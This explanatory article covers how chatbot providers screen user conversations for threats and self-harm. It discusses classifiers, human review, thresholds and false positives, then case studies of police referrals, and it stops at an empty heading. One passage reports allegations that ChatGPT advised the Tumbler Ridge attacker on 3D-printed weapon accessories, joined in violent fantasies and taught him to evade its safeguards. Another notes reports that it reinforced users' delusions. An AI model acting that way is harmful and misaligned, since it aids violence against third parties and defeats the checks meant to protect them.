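# Safety monitoring of AI conversations and confidential speech

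## What are safety monitoring and confidential speech, and why do they conflict?

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that he wants to die, or that he keeps picturing an attack on his manager. He has told nobody else and believes nobody will read it. Probably no human will, but the company that runs the chatbot scans conversations for signs of danger, and if its software rates his words as serious, an employee or contractor may read the conversation. If that reader concludes that he is about to hurt someone else, the company may tell the police.

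In safety monitoring, the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) uses automated systems and human reviewers to check users' conversations for misuse or danger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its monitoring in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag some conversations, in part by using classifiers, which are programs that assign a text to a category such as "possible threat". Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Such a report, made without a request from the authorities, is called a proactive referral. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and gave no breakdown.

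Confidential speech is what someone tells a chosen listener on the understanding that no one else will learn of it, except in cases they both know about. The man in the example thinks he is speaking confidentially.

### Privacy, anonymity, confidentiality and privilege

People arguing about monitoring often confuse privacy, anonymity, confidentiality and privilege. Privacy is the broadest term and concerns who gets to learn something about a person, and on what terms. Anonymity means that a person's words aren't linked to their name. A caller to a crisis line who withholds his name is anonymous, although the volunteer hears everything he says. Confidentiality means that the listener, who usually knows who is speaking, keeps what was said secret, as a doctor does. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence. A friend who has kept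 a secret for years may still have to reveal it in court, because conversations between friends aren't privileged.

A chatbot account offers little of any of these. Most people sign in with an email address, and many pay by card, so few are anonymous to the provider. Confidentiality depends mainly on the provider's policy and its exceptions. The law professor Theodore Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in its interface. Feature names can also confuse users. Christakis explains that "temporary" or "incognito" modes generally keep a chat out of model training and out of the user's history, where others using the same device could see it, but the provider can still hold it for a short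 time and check it for abuse.

Conversations with AI also lack legal privilege, as the headline of TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) states. In OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked for these conversations to receive the protection given to privileged ones, and for technical measures to prevent even OpenAI's employees from accessing them. His proposal still includes monitoring, since automated systems would continue to look for serious misuse and the most critical risks might go to a human reader.

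*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which many people believed that health privacy laws such as HIPAA, the main US statute, covered their chats. These laws do not cover most chatbot platforms.

### What people confide, and how many do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The service had close to a billion weekly users by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

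Practical guidance, information and writing make up nearly 80% of the conversations that Chatterji and colleagues classified, and self-expression is a small share. OpenAI's summary of the same research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 11% of messages as "expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play. These categories understate how much people reveal, because a question about a lump, a debt or an expired visa can disclose as much to the provider as a confession.

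Health is the clearest case. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about health in a given week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. In the United States, seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defined as 8am to 5pm. That is only somewhat more than an even spread would give, since the remaining hours make up more than 60% of the day, but people still commonly ask when no doctor's office would answer.

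Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked more narrowly at conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers drew a random sample of one million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 of this kind, or 6%. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of them, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Some people asked about medication doses, infant care or immigration. Some told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and they may have had no one else to ask.

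Signs of acute distress appear in a much smaller share of use, but they still involve a large number of people. The estimates below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies each share to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
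|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI cautions that because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the results considerably, and that a system sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some harmless conversations. The table is therefore not a count of patients. But even if the true numbers were a third of these, several hundred thousand people a week would be writing about suicide to a single company's product.

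People disclose more to companion apps, which let them talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use one such app, Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chat histories totaling 4,664 sessions. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions, engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, and played out dark scenarios on illicit or taboo themes in 30.7%. People willing to give researchers such chats are probably not typical, so these percentages may not apply to other users. The dark role-play still matters for monitoring, because people can describe an invented murder and a planned one in many of the same words. Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer close contacts were somewhat more inclined to tell the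 chatbot personal things. The association was weak, but it suggests that some of the most open users have few other people to tell.

### Why people value a listener who keeps quiet

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen users of companion apps, mostly Replika, about what they share and why. Many described a listener that is always available and never judges. One found it easier to talk to Replika than to friends because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Chiu and Foote borrow a distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns the partner in the conversation, and vertical privacy, which concerns the institution behind the channel. On a social network, the friend and the platform are separate parties, but a chatbot company runs both the conversation partner and the channel. The interviewees felt safe with the companion but wary of the company, so several limited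 what they said.

Confidential speech matters because people decide what to say by guessing who will hear it. Shame keeps people from seeking help, and telling someone for the first time is easier when it has no consequences. People also write down terrible thoughts to find out whether they mean them, and usually they don't. In medicine and law, good advice depends on complete facts. A man who leaves out how much he drinks gets a worse answer about his liver, and a woman who wants to know whether she broke the law last year has to describe what she did. Political dissidents and whistleblowers need confidentiality because a government or an employer could punish them for what they say.

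### Why providers monitor

Violence is the reason for monitoring that companies discuss most. People ask chatbots about attacks for many purposes, including news, history and fiction, and a few are planning one. The pressure to catch those few grew when Altman apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police to an account it had banned months before a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* covers the apology.

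Reports of child abuse material far outnumber police referrals. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. That is an average of about 63,000 a quarter, roughly three hundred times the 200 or so police referrals that the company counted in the following quarter. Software can also compare an uploaded image with a list of known illegal files, and a match leaves little to interpret, whereas a sentence about killing someone is at most evidence of a future act.

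Fraudsters also use chatbots. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). The company's usage policies also forbid weapons development, and Altman has listed a massive cybersecurity incident among the dangers that might justify human review.

Liability also gives companies a reason to monitor conversations, because they can be sued over a death they failed to prevent but hardly ever over a harmless chat that a reviewer read. A California court has combined a number of mental health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* adds that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. Critics think such suits make surveillance worse, and Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) argues that liability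 regimes consistently lead to more monitoring and reporting. Even so, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the announcement that Techdirt attacked, said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Providers and others also use conversations for purposes unrelated to safety. All five companies in Christakis's comparison train their models on consumer chats by default, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Contractors have reportedly read hundreds of real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, The Next Web, 2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) describes how employers can see what staff type into workplace tools and how courts can obtain chats in a lawsuit. These practices raise separate questions about consent and commercial gain, but they also complicate the evidence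 on safety monitoring, because a user who holds back may be thinking of advertisers or his boss rather than the police.

### How the two collide

For some kinds of misuse, monitoring and confidential speech hardly conflict. A scammer who wants forty love letters is using the chatbot as a tool, and monitoring works if the fear of detection drives him away. But the man who writes about his manager at night is confiding in the chatbot, and if he stops, the danger remains and the provider can no longer see it. Monitoring can prevent this kind of harm only if people keep disclosing, and they may stop if they know they are being monitored.

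An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose 400 people in real danger would confide in a chatbot they believed to be unmonitored, and the conversation alone would turn 10% of them, or 40 people, away from harm by calming them or pointing them to a crisis line. Suppose also that monitoring would rescue a further 5% of those who confide. If all 400 still confide when they are monitored, the total rises to 60. If a third of them stop confiding, it is 40, the same as without monitoring, and if half stop, it is only 30. In general, monitoring helps more people only if the fraction who keep confiding is larger than *p*/(*p* + *m*), where *p* is the share helped by the conversation alone and *m* is the extra share helped by monitoring.

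The result therefore depends heavily on *p*, whose true value nobody knows. If talking to a chatbot does people a lot of good, even a modest loss of candour does a lot of harm. If it does them no good, monitoring is better as long as it rescues anyone, however many people fall silent. The conversation may also do harm. Futurism has reported on delusions that ChatGPT reinforced and that ended in stalking and violence, and OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. People whom the chatbot makes worse would benefit from falling silent. The calculation also omits everyone who was never dangerous, such as novelists, frightened patients and people who are merely angry. They too may censor themselves, or have their conversations reported by mistake.

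Secret monitoring would preserve candour for a while, but referrals lead to arrests, which newspapers report. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) told readers about a Florida woman arrested over alleged threats in her chats with Claude, and so showed them that a stranger might read theirs. Until such news reaches them, many users talk freely because they misunderstand the terms. Christakis argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some people hold back and others say more than they would if they knew whether their conversations were confidential. Safety monitoring benefits when people say more than they otherwise would.

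Counting the people rescued cannot settle the ethical question of whether monitoring is appropriate, given the terms on which people speak. Someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs its owner even if she never finds out and keeps writing as before. Surveys and experiments can address whether monitoring discourages people from speaking. Whether it prevents harm depends on how well the screening works and on what police, families or doctors do after a report. Evidence on this is the hardest to get, because nobody can count the attacks that a referral stopped or the messages that a worried user decided not to send.

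## How are conversations screened, and how accurate can screening be?

Suppose the man who keeps picturing an attack on his manager types, "He won't be laughing on Monday." He may be planning a shooting, preparing to resign, or writing a thriller. In April 2026, OpenAI described the stages such a message goes through before the company dismisses the case, bans the user, or tells the police.

### From message to decision

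OpenAI says it uses blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models for automated detection, the first stage of screening. These tools differ a good deal in what they can detect, and OpenAI does not explain how it combines them.

The simplest screening method is a blocklist. Software compares a message with a list of forbidden items, such as words, phrases or web links, and flags any match. This costs almost nothing, but it misses anything not on the list. A list of violent words would miss the man's sentence, which contains none, and a list that included "shoot" would flag harmless messages from wedding photographers.

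Hash matching screens files by computing a hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes of known illegal images. Some hashes match only exact copies. Others still match after someone has cropped or resized the picture, but they occasionally match the wrong one. Neither kind can identify an entirely new picture.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, or 84%, and a classifier that looks for new material produced another 2,018. The classifier has the harder task because it has to assess what a picture shows. For example, a parent might photograph a child's rash for a doctor. The photograph would not match any known abuse image, but a classifier could mistake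 it for abuse.

Developers train classifiers on examples of text that people have labelled. A classifier then gives each new text a score, say 0.62 out of 1 for "possible threat", and the system flags any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the provider. "He won't be laughing on Monday" might score quite low on its own. It should score higher if the classifier also receives the user's earlier questions about when his manager arrives at work, and lower if it receives his chapter outline.

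A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A provider can give it a written policy and a whole conversation, and ask whether the user appears to be planning violence. It should handle fiction and sarcasm better than a classifier that only produces a score, but it needs more computing power for each conversation. It is therefore well suited to checking conversations that simpler tools have already flagged, though OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses a reasoning model this way.

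Accuracy also depends on how much text the tools receive. Microsoft (2026) runs each prompt to its chatbot Copilot through several classifiers before the model answers, along with the conversation history and the company's standing instructions to the model. OpenAI looks further back because, according to its notice, a message can seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. Its systems also analyse users' behaviour as well as their words. In an earlier report on scams, cyberattacks and state propaganda, the company said that it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. That approach is better suited to detecting a fraud ring that repeats itself across many accounts than a person with one account and one grievance, who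 leaves much less of a pattern.

If the system flags the man's message, a trained reviewer reviews it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. Reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. They can dismiss the case, move it down the queue, find a breach of policy, or send it on for closer examination. If OpenAI bans the man, it may also ban his other accounts and tries to stop him from opening new ones, but he can appeal.

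Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI may judge a risk imminent and credible enough for a referral even if the user never stated a target, a means and a time. The man has given a target of sorts and a day, so investigators would look through his other chats for the means. They will probably refer him if they find questions about ammunition, or close the case if they find chapters of a thriller. Often they will presumably find neither and have to judge an angry sentence on its own.

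OpenAI has described this sequence in more detail than its competitors. For *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six American providers and found that only OpenAI said that people decide whether to make a referral. None of the six disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral.

### What the other providers screen and keep

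Microsoft also uses classifiers to look for language that suggests suicidal intent. When they detect it, Copilot breaks off the conversation and offers crisis resources such as the 988 lifeline. The company scans uploaded images for child abuse, and uploaded files for malicious code or text about illegal activity. Microsoft says in an undated FAQ that staff may read conversations when they suspect a breach of the rules, and that users cannot opt out of this review. Some outside research organisations also review Copilot conversations, for instance to study how people search for extremist content.

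Google lets users limit human review of their chats but not avoid it, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). If users turn off the "Keep Activity" setting or open a temporary chat, reviewers can't use their new chats to improve the product unless they submit feedback. Google may still have people read those chats to protect itself, its users or the public. It separates chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors, which protects users' identities but presumably prevents contractors from checking what else a user has written.

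Meta uses a separate AI system to look for teenagers' conversations about suicide or self-harm, so that it can alert parents who supervise the account. Staff read every flagged chat before an alert goes out, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). Cheon and colleagues report that, in the terms for its chatbot generally, Meta says only that review may be automated or manual.

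xAI, which makes Grok, has published the least detail about its procedure. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* allows the company to process what users write in order to detect illegal activity or breaches of its terms. Its consumer terms, which Cheon and colleagues quote, also let authorised staff review content to investigate possible misuse.

Reviewers can look back only as far as the provider has kept conversations. The table draws on OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

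| Provider | Chats that the user deletes or marks as temporary | Chats that the provider flags or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons | May keep banned content for longer, with no stated limit |
| Anthropic | Deleted chats removed from storage within 30 days | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 years |
| Google | Temporary chats kept for 72 hours | Reviewed chats for up to 3 years, even if the user deletes his activity |

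Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, but users can delete them sooner. xAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days, according to an entry in ConductAtlas' database, which tracks companies' terms.

At Anthropic, a classifier's score for a conversation can outlast the text by five years. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks a novelist's chat as a threat in 2026. By 2029 the company may have deleted the chapter in the chat, which would show that she was writing fiction, but kept the score. A reviewer who finds the score then has no way to check it.

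### Why most flags are wrong

Three numbers determine how far anyone should trust a flag. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly dangerous users whom the system flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless users whom it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all users who are truly dangerous. Together they give the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged users who are truly dangerous:

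PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The fraction divides the number of dangerous people the system flags by the total number of people it flags. When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence, and a classifier flags 90% of those 1,000 and one in a thousand of everyone else. This classifier would be excellent, but it would flag about a million harmless people along with 900 dangerous ones, so only about 0.09% of its flags would be correct.

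Suppose human reviewers forward 80% of the dangerous cases and 0.5% of the harmless ones to investigators, who then keep 90% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones they receive.

| Who remains (hypothetical) | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
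| After human review | 720 | about 5,000 | 12.6% |
| After investigation | 648 | about 250 | 72% |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a remaining user is dangerous by the share of dangerous cases it keeps, divided by the share of harmless cases it keeps. The classifier multiplies the odds by 900, the reviewers by 160 and the investigators by 18. Since the odds start at one in a million, no single stage could make a remaining user likely to be dangerous. Together, the stages miss 352 of the 1,000 dangerous users, although each stage catches at least 80% of those who reach it.

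The figure for human reviewers is the most doubtful. It requires them to clear 99.5% of the harmless conversations that reach them, all of which the classifier has already wrongly flagged. If a thriller writer's chat is realistic enough to fool the classifier, it may fool a person too. If reviewers forwarded 5% of the harmless cases instead of 0.5%, about 50,000 harmless people would be referred to the investigators, and the PPV at that stage would fall from 12.6% to 1.4%.

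The work would also be monotonous. At five minutes each, a million flagged conversations would take about 83,000 hours to read, roughly a year's work for 46 people. A reviewer who reads forty a day would come across a truly dangerous user about once every 28 working days. Reviewers could easily stop expecting one, or start escalating anything frightening after a publicised attack.

The result also depends on *p*, which no one knows. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning violence, 59% of the people remaining after human review would be dangerous. If only 100 were, the share would be 1.4%.

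Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent are much more common than planned violence. At the base rate of 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for them, the same hypothetical classifier would be right in 57% of its flags before anyone read them. But a correct flag would mean only that the person had written explicitly about suicide, not that they would attempt it. Suppose that one in 200 of the people who write this way made an attempt in the following week (another invented figure). Even if a classifier recognised every such message and made no mistakes, only 0.5% of the people it flagged would make an attempt that week. A better classifier couldn't fix this, because the messages don't contain the information needed to tell who will make an attempt.

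A published false-positive rate would also need to specify whether it counts errors per user or per message, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier checks each message and wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 messages a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, and among a billion such people the system would flag 95 million. To keep the yearly rate at one user in a thousand, the classifier could make only about one error per million messages. Real errors cluster, which lowers the number of people affected but concentrates the flags on people who often write about dark subjects.

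An average can hide how heavily false flags fall on some groups. If 1% of the billion users, say crime writers and people who vent their anger in writing, received half of the million false flags, each of them would have a 5% chance of one, fifty times the average. Microsoft describes a related problem in its transparency note, where it warns that a system might treat prompts containing the word "gay" as potentially harmful. It also says that Copilot's underlying models work best in English. If the same is true of its classifiers, people who write in other languages face more false flags or more missed harmful conversations.

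### What moving the threshold does

A provider can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but will then miss more dangerous users. The next table shows four thresholds for the same billion users. The error rates are again invented, and the last column assumes that human reviewers still forward 80% of dangerous cases and 0.5% of harmless ones.

| Threshold (hypothetical) | Dangerous users flagged | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users flagged | PPV of a flag | PPV after human review |
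|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 30 | 5 million | 0.02% | 3% |
| Medium | 900 | 100 | 1 million | 0.09% | 12.6% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 100,000 | 0.6% | 49% |
| Very high | 300 | 700 | 10,000 | 2.9% | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 300 more dangerous people and flags 900,000 more harmless ones, or 3,000 for each additional dangerous person caught. Lowering it again to the low threshold catches only 70 more and flags about 57,000 more harmless people for each. The last column probably makes the strict settings look better than they are, since the few harmless chats that score very high are also the ones a human reader is most likely to mistake for dangerous.

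Where to set the threshold depends on what happens after a flag. Let *b* be the harm that acting on a truly dangerous person prevents on average, and *c* the harm that the same action does to a harmless one. If the chance that a given person is dangerous is *q*, acting does more good than harm when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means when

*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

When the response is to display a crisis line number, *c* is close to zero, so acting on a faint suspicion makes sense. *c* is higher when the response is a visit from armed police. Someone who thinks that failing to act on a dangerous person is 20 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless one should refer any case with a *q* above 4.8%. Someone who thinks it is only four times as bad should refer only cases above 20%. In the hypothetical example, an average case after human review has a *q* of 12.6%, so the first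 person would refer it to the police and the second would not, even if they agreed about all the facts of the case.

Meta has made such a choice openly for its alerts to parents. When a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta errs "on the side of caution" and sends the alert, and it concedes that some parents will receive one without real cause for concern. The company calls this the right starting point and says it will keep monitoring the results. Its policy treats a needless alert as a small harm compared with a missed one, which is plausible for many families, though less so when the teenager was writing about the parent who gets the alert.

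Even a mild automated response has drawbacks. Copilot disengages when its classifiers detect suicidal intent, so a false positive can end a harmless conversation. Even when the flag is correct, disengaging can end a conversation that was helping the user. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review its chatbot's answers, partly to avoid shutting such conversations down too abruptly.

In 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible. Cheon and colleagues point out that the attacker's account had already gone through automated detection and human review before OpenAI banned it, so the outcome depended on the threshold for referral, and better detection would not have changed it. A lower threshold should catch more such cases but also refer more harmless users to the police. OpenAI has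 not published an estimate of either effect.

### What providers publish about their errors

Providers publish counts of bans and reports, but outsiders need error rates to judge the screening. According to Christakis, as cited by Cheon and colleagues, companies mostly do not disclose the criteria, volumes or error rates of their police referrals.

Anthropic's figures on banned accounts come closest to measuring how accurate screening is. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. Its screening may have become less accurate, its staff may have become more lenient, or it may have banned a different mix of people.

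These figures help estimate the share of bans that were wrong, but not the false-positive rate, which would require the number of harmless users. The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of all bans, which is close to a minimum because many wrongly banned users never appeal. If users who didn't appeal deserved a reversal as often as those who did appeal, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The bans also cover breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so the figures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic recognises threats.

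Companies test their systems internally. Microsoft collects conversations that target particular risks, some from human participants and some generated by software. Language models or trained people then score the results. Microsoft publishes the method but not the scores. Even good scores would need careful interpretation, because PPV depends on how common dangerous cases are. The hypothetical classifier described above would have a PPV of 99.9% on a test set in which half of the conversations are dangerous, but 0.09% among the billion users.

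Demonstrating a very low false-positive rate also takes many labeled examples. By a standard rule of thumb, if a classifier flags none of *n* harmless examples, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that its classifier wrongly flags fewer than one in a million harmless messages, a company would need to test it on about three million messages that someone had reliably judged harmless.

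Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because no one reviews the conversations that the system did not flag. The provider could check a random sample of them, but in the hypothetical example, only 100 dangerous users remain among nearly a billion unflagged ones. Reading the chats of a million of these users, chosen at random, would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the 100, and would be far more intrusive than the monitoring it was meant to check.

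In practice, companies learn from the news which cases they missed. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who return under a new account. The company told Canada's minister for AI that this system had missed a second account belonging to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. OpenAI discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. If a banned user returns undetected and harms nobody, the error would probably never be counted.

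OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of them had concerned harmless people, the company would have wrongly reported only about one in five million of its weekly users. The count doesn't show what share of the referrals were mistaken. It also excludes users whose chats a reviewer opened and dismissed, and OpenAI's April notice gives no count of them.

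## What has happened when companies reported users, and when they did not?

In a few cases, enough has become public to show what a provider knew about a user, what it decided and what happened afterwards. In the deadliest case, the provider decided not to call the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had been writing scenarios of gun violence. Employees read the conversations, and the company banned the account. According to doc.surf's *deaths linked to chatbots*, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some thought the posts might signal real-world violence. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* reports that OpenAI decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, an imminent and credible risk to others, so it did not tell the police.

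The user later had a second account, which OpenAI failed to notice. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and wounded several others. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the province's first steps towards legal action. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

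On 26 February, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, and described the looser criteria that it now uses for referrals.

Detection had worked in June 2025, so the dispute is about the old threshold, which required a threat to be credible and imminent. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if they are likely to do so soon. In June the attack was still eight months away. If "imminent" means days or weeks, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly and still failed to report someone who went on to kill. An imminence test works well for a person who announces an attack for tonight, but badly for someone whose interest in violence grows over a year, because on any given day an attack that week is unlikely.

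But dropping the test would mean reporting more harmless users. Judging OpenAI's decision fairly requires knowing how many similar accounts it banned in the same months without calling the police, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. The old threshold would look reckless if one in twenty did, but more defensible than the Tumbler Ridge case alone suggests if it was only one in thousands.

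Detection worked much less well after the ban. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a media investigation's claim that, in the months before the shooting, ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. The chatbot also taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. If these conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI missed both a returning user and the kind of material that had led it to ban the first account.

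When a company bans someone without telling anyone else, it loses the one account it knew to watch, and the person can open another account there or move to a competitor. No family member, school or police officer learns what the company saw. A ban can keep a dangerous user from using the tool, but a person doesn't need ChatGPT to carry out a school shooting.

Outsiders still cannot read the June conversations in full, so they cannot check whether the conversations met even the old criteria. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. The company was challenging the order in October, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

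### Two stalking cases

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach, Florida, began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report, describes how the conversations changed. At first he wrote about his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went, his jealousy of other men and his hope of getting back together. Soon he wrote about raping her, killing her and then killing himself. He said he would kill her before the end of the month, and by May he was also threatening her family.

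According to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on the Palm Beach Post, he wrote that he would wait with flowers in the car park of her gym and would shoot her and himself if she refused to take him back. He also told ChatGPT that she did not yet know about these threats. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to the South Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026).

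OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and the company reported Zhou to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages, but not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw signs of repeated rehearsal and planning, and did not think he was just venting. Police then visited the former girlfriend, who was 21, to make sure she was safe.

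She had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. He had then pursued her with calls, texts and social media messages, and when she tried to block him, he kept contacting her from app-generated numbers. She had saved screenshots of many of these messages, some of which were sexual, insulting or threatening. Detectives compared the screenshots with the chat logs and arrested him about six days after the sheriff's office received the records.

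Prosecutors charged Zhou with three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison: aggravated stalking, written threats to kill, and unlawful use of a mobile phone. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August under a deal that kept him out of prison. The court withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction on his record, and put him on probation for eight years. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, stay away from his former girlfriend, have no guns, and complete a psychological programme.

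Of the public cases, this one best supports referral. The police could act once they had combined what the woman knew about the harassment with what OpenAI knew about the plan for the gym car park. She had not known about the plan, and OpenAI could not see most of the harassment. The messages to her also showed that the user was acting outside the chat, which no transcript can establish. Someone who is already evading his target's attempts to block him is in a very different position from someone who writes revenge fantasies and contacts nobody.

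The report ended an ongoing campaign of stalking, although the victim's screenshots might have been enough for a stalking charge without the chats. It is unclear whether the report also prevented a murder, and conflicting published dates add to the uncertainty. 박 says the conversations about killing her by the end of the month took place in March, while APPSO's summary dates them to May. If Zhou wrote this in March, his deadline had passed at least a month before the sheriff's office heard of him, and he had not acted. If he wrote it in May, the arrest may have come just in time. An AI-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) concludes that the intervention "plausibly prevented harm". The stalking alone justifies that wording, but showing that Zhou would have killed her would take much more evidence.

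OpenAI allegedly handled another man's case very differently. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit by a woman suing as Jane Doe. She says the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. According to the suit, a human safety team reviewed the account the next day, and it included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming the people he was targeting. She says OpenAI knew he was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in the logs or to cut off his access.

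These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI may dispute them in court. But if they are accurate, the lack of a target cannot explain why the company stayed silent. They also show a limit of referring cases only to the police. Doe wanted someone to warn the people he had named. Zhou's former girlfriend learned of the danger when police came to see her, but only after OpenAI's report had passed through the FBI and the sheriff's office.

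### Carli Heller

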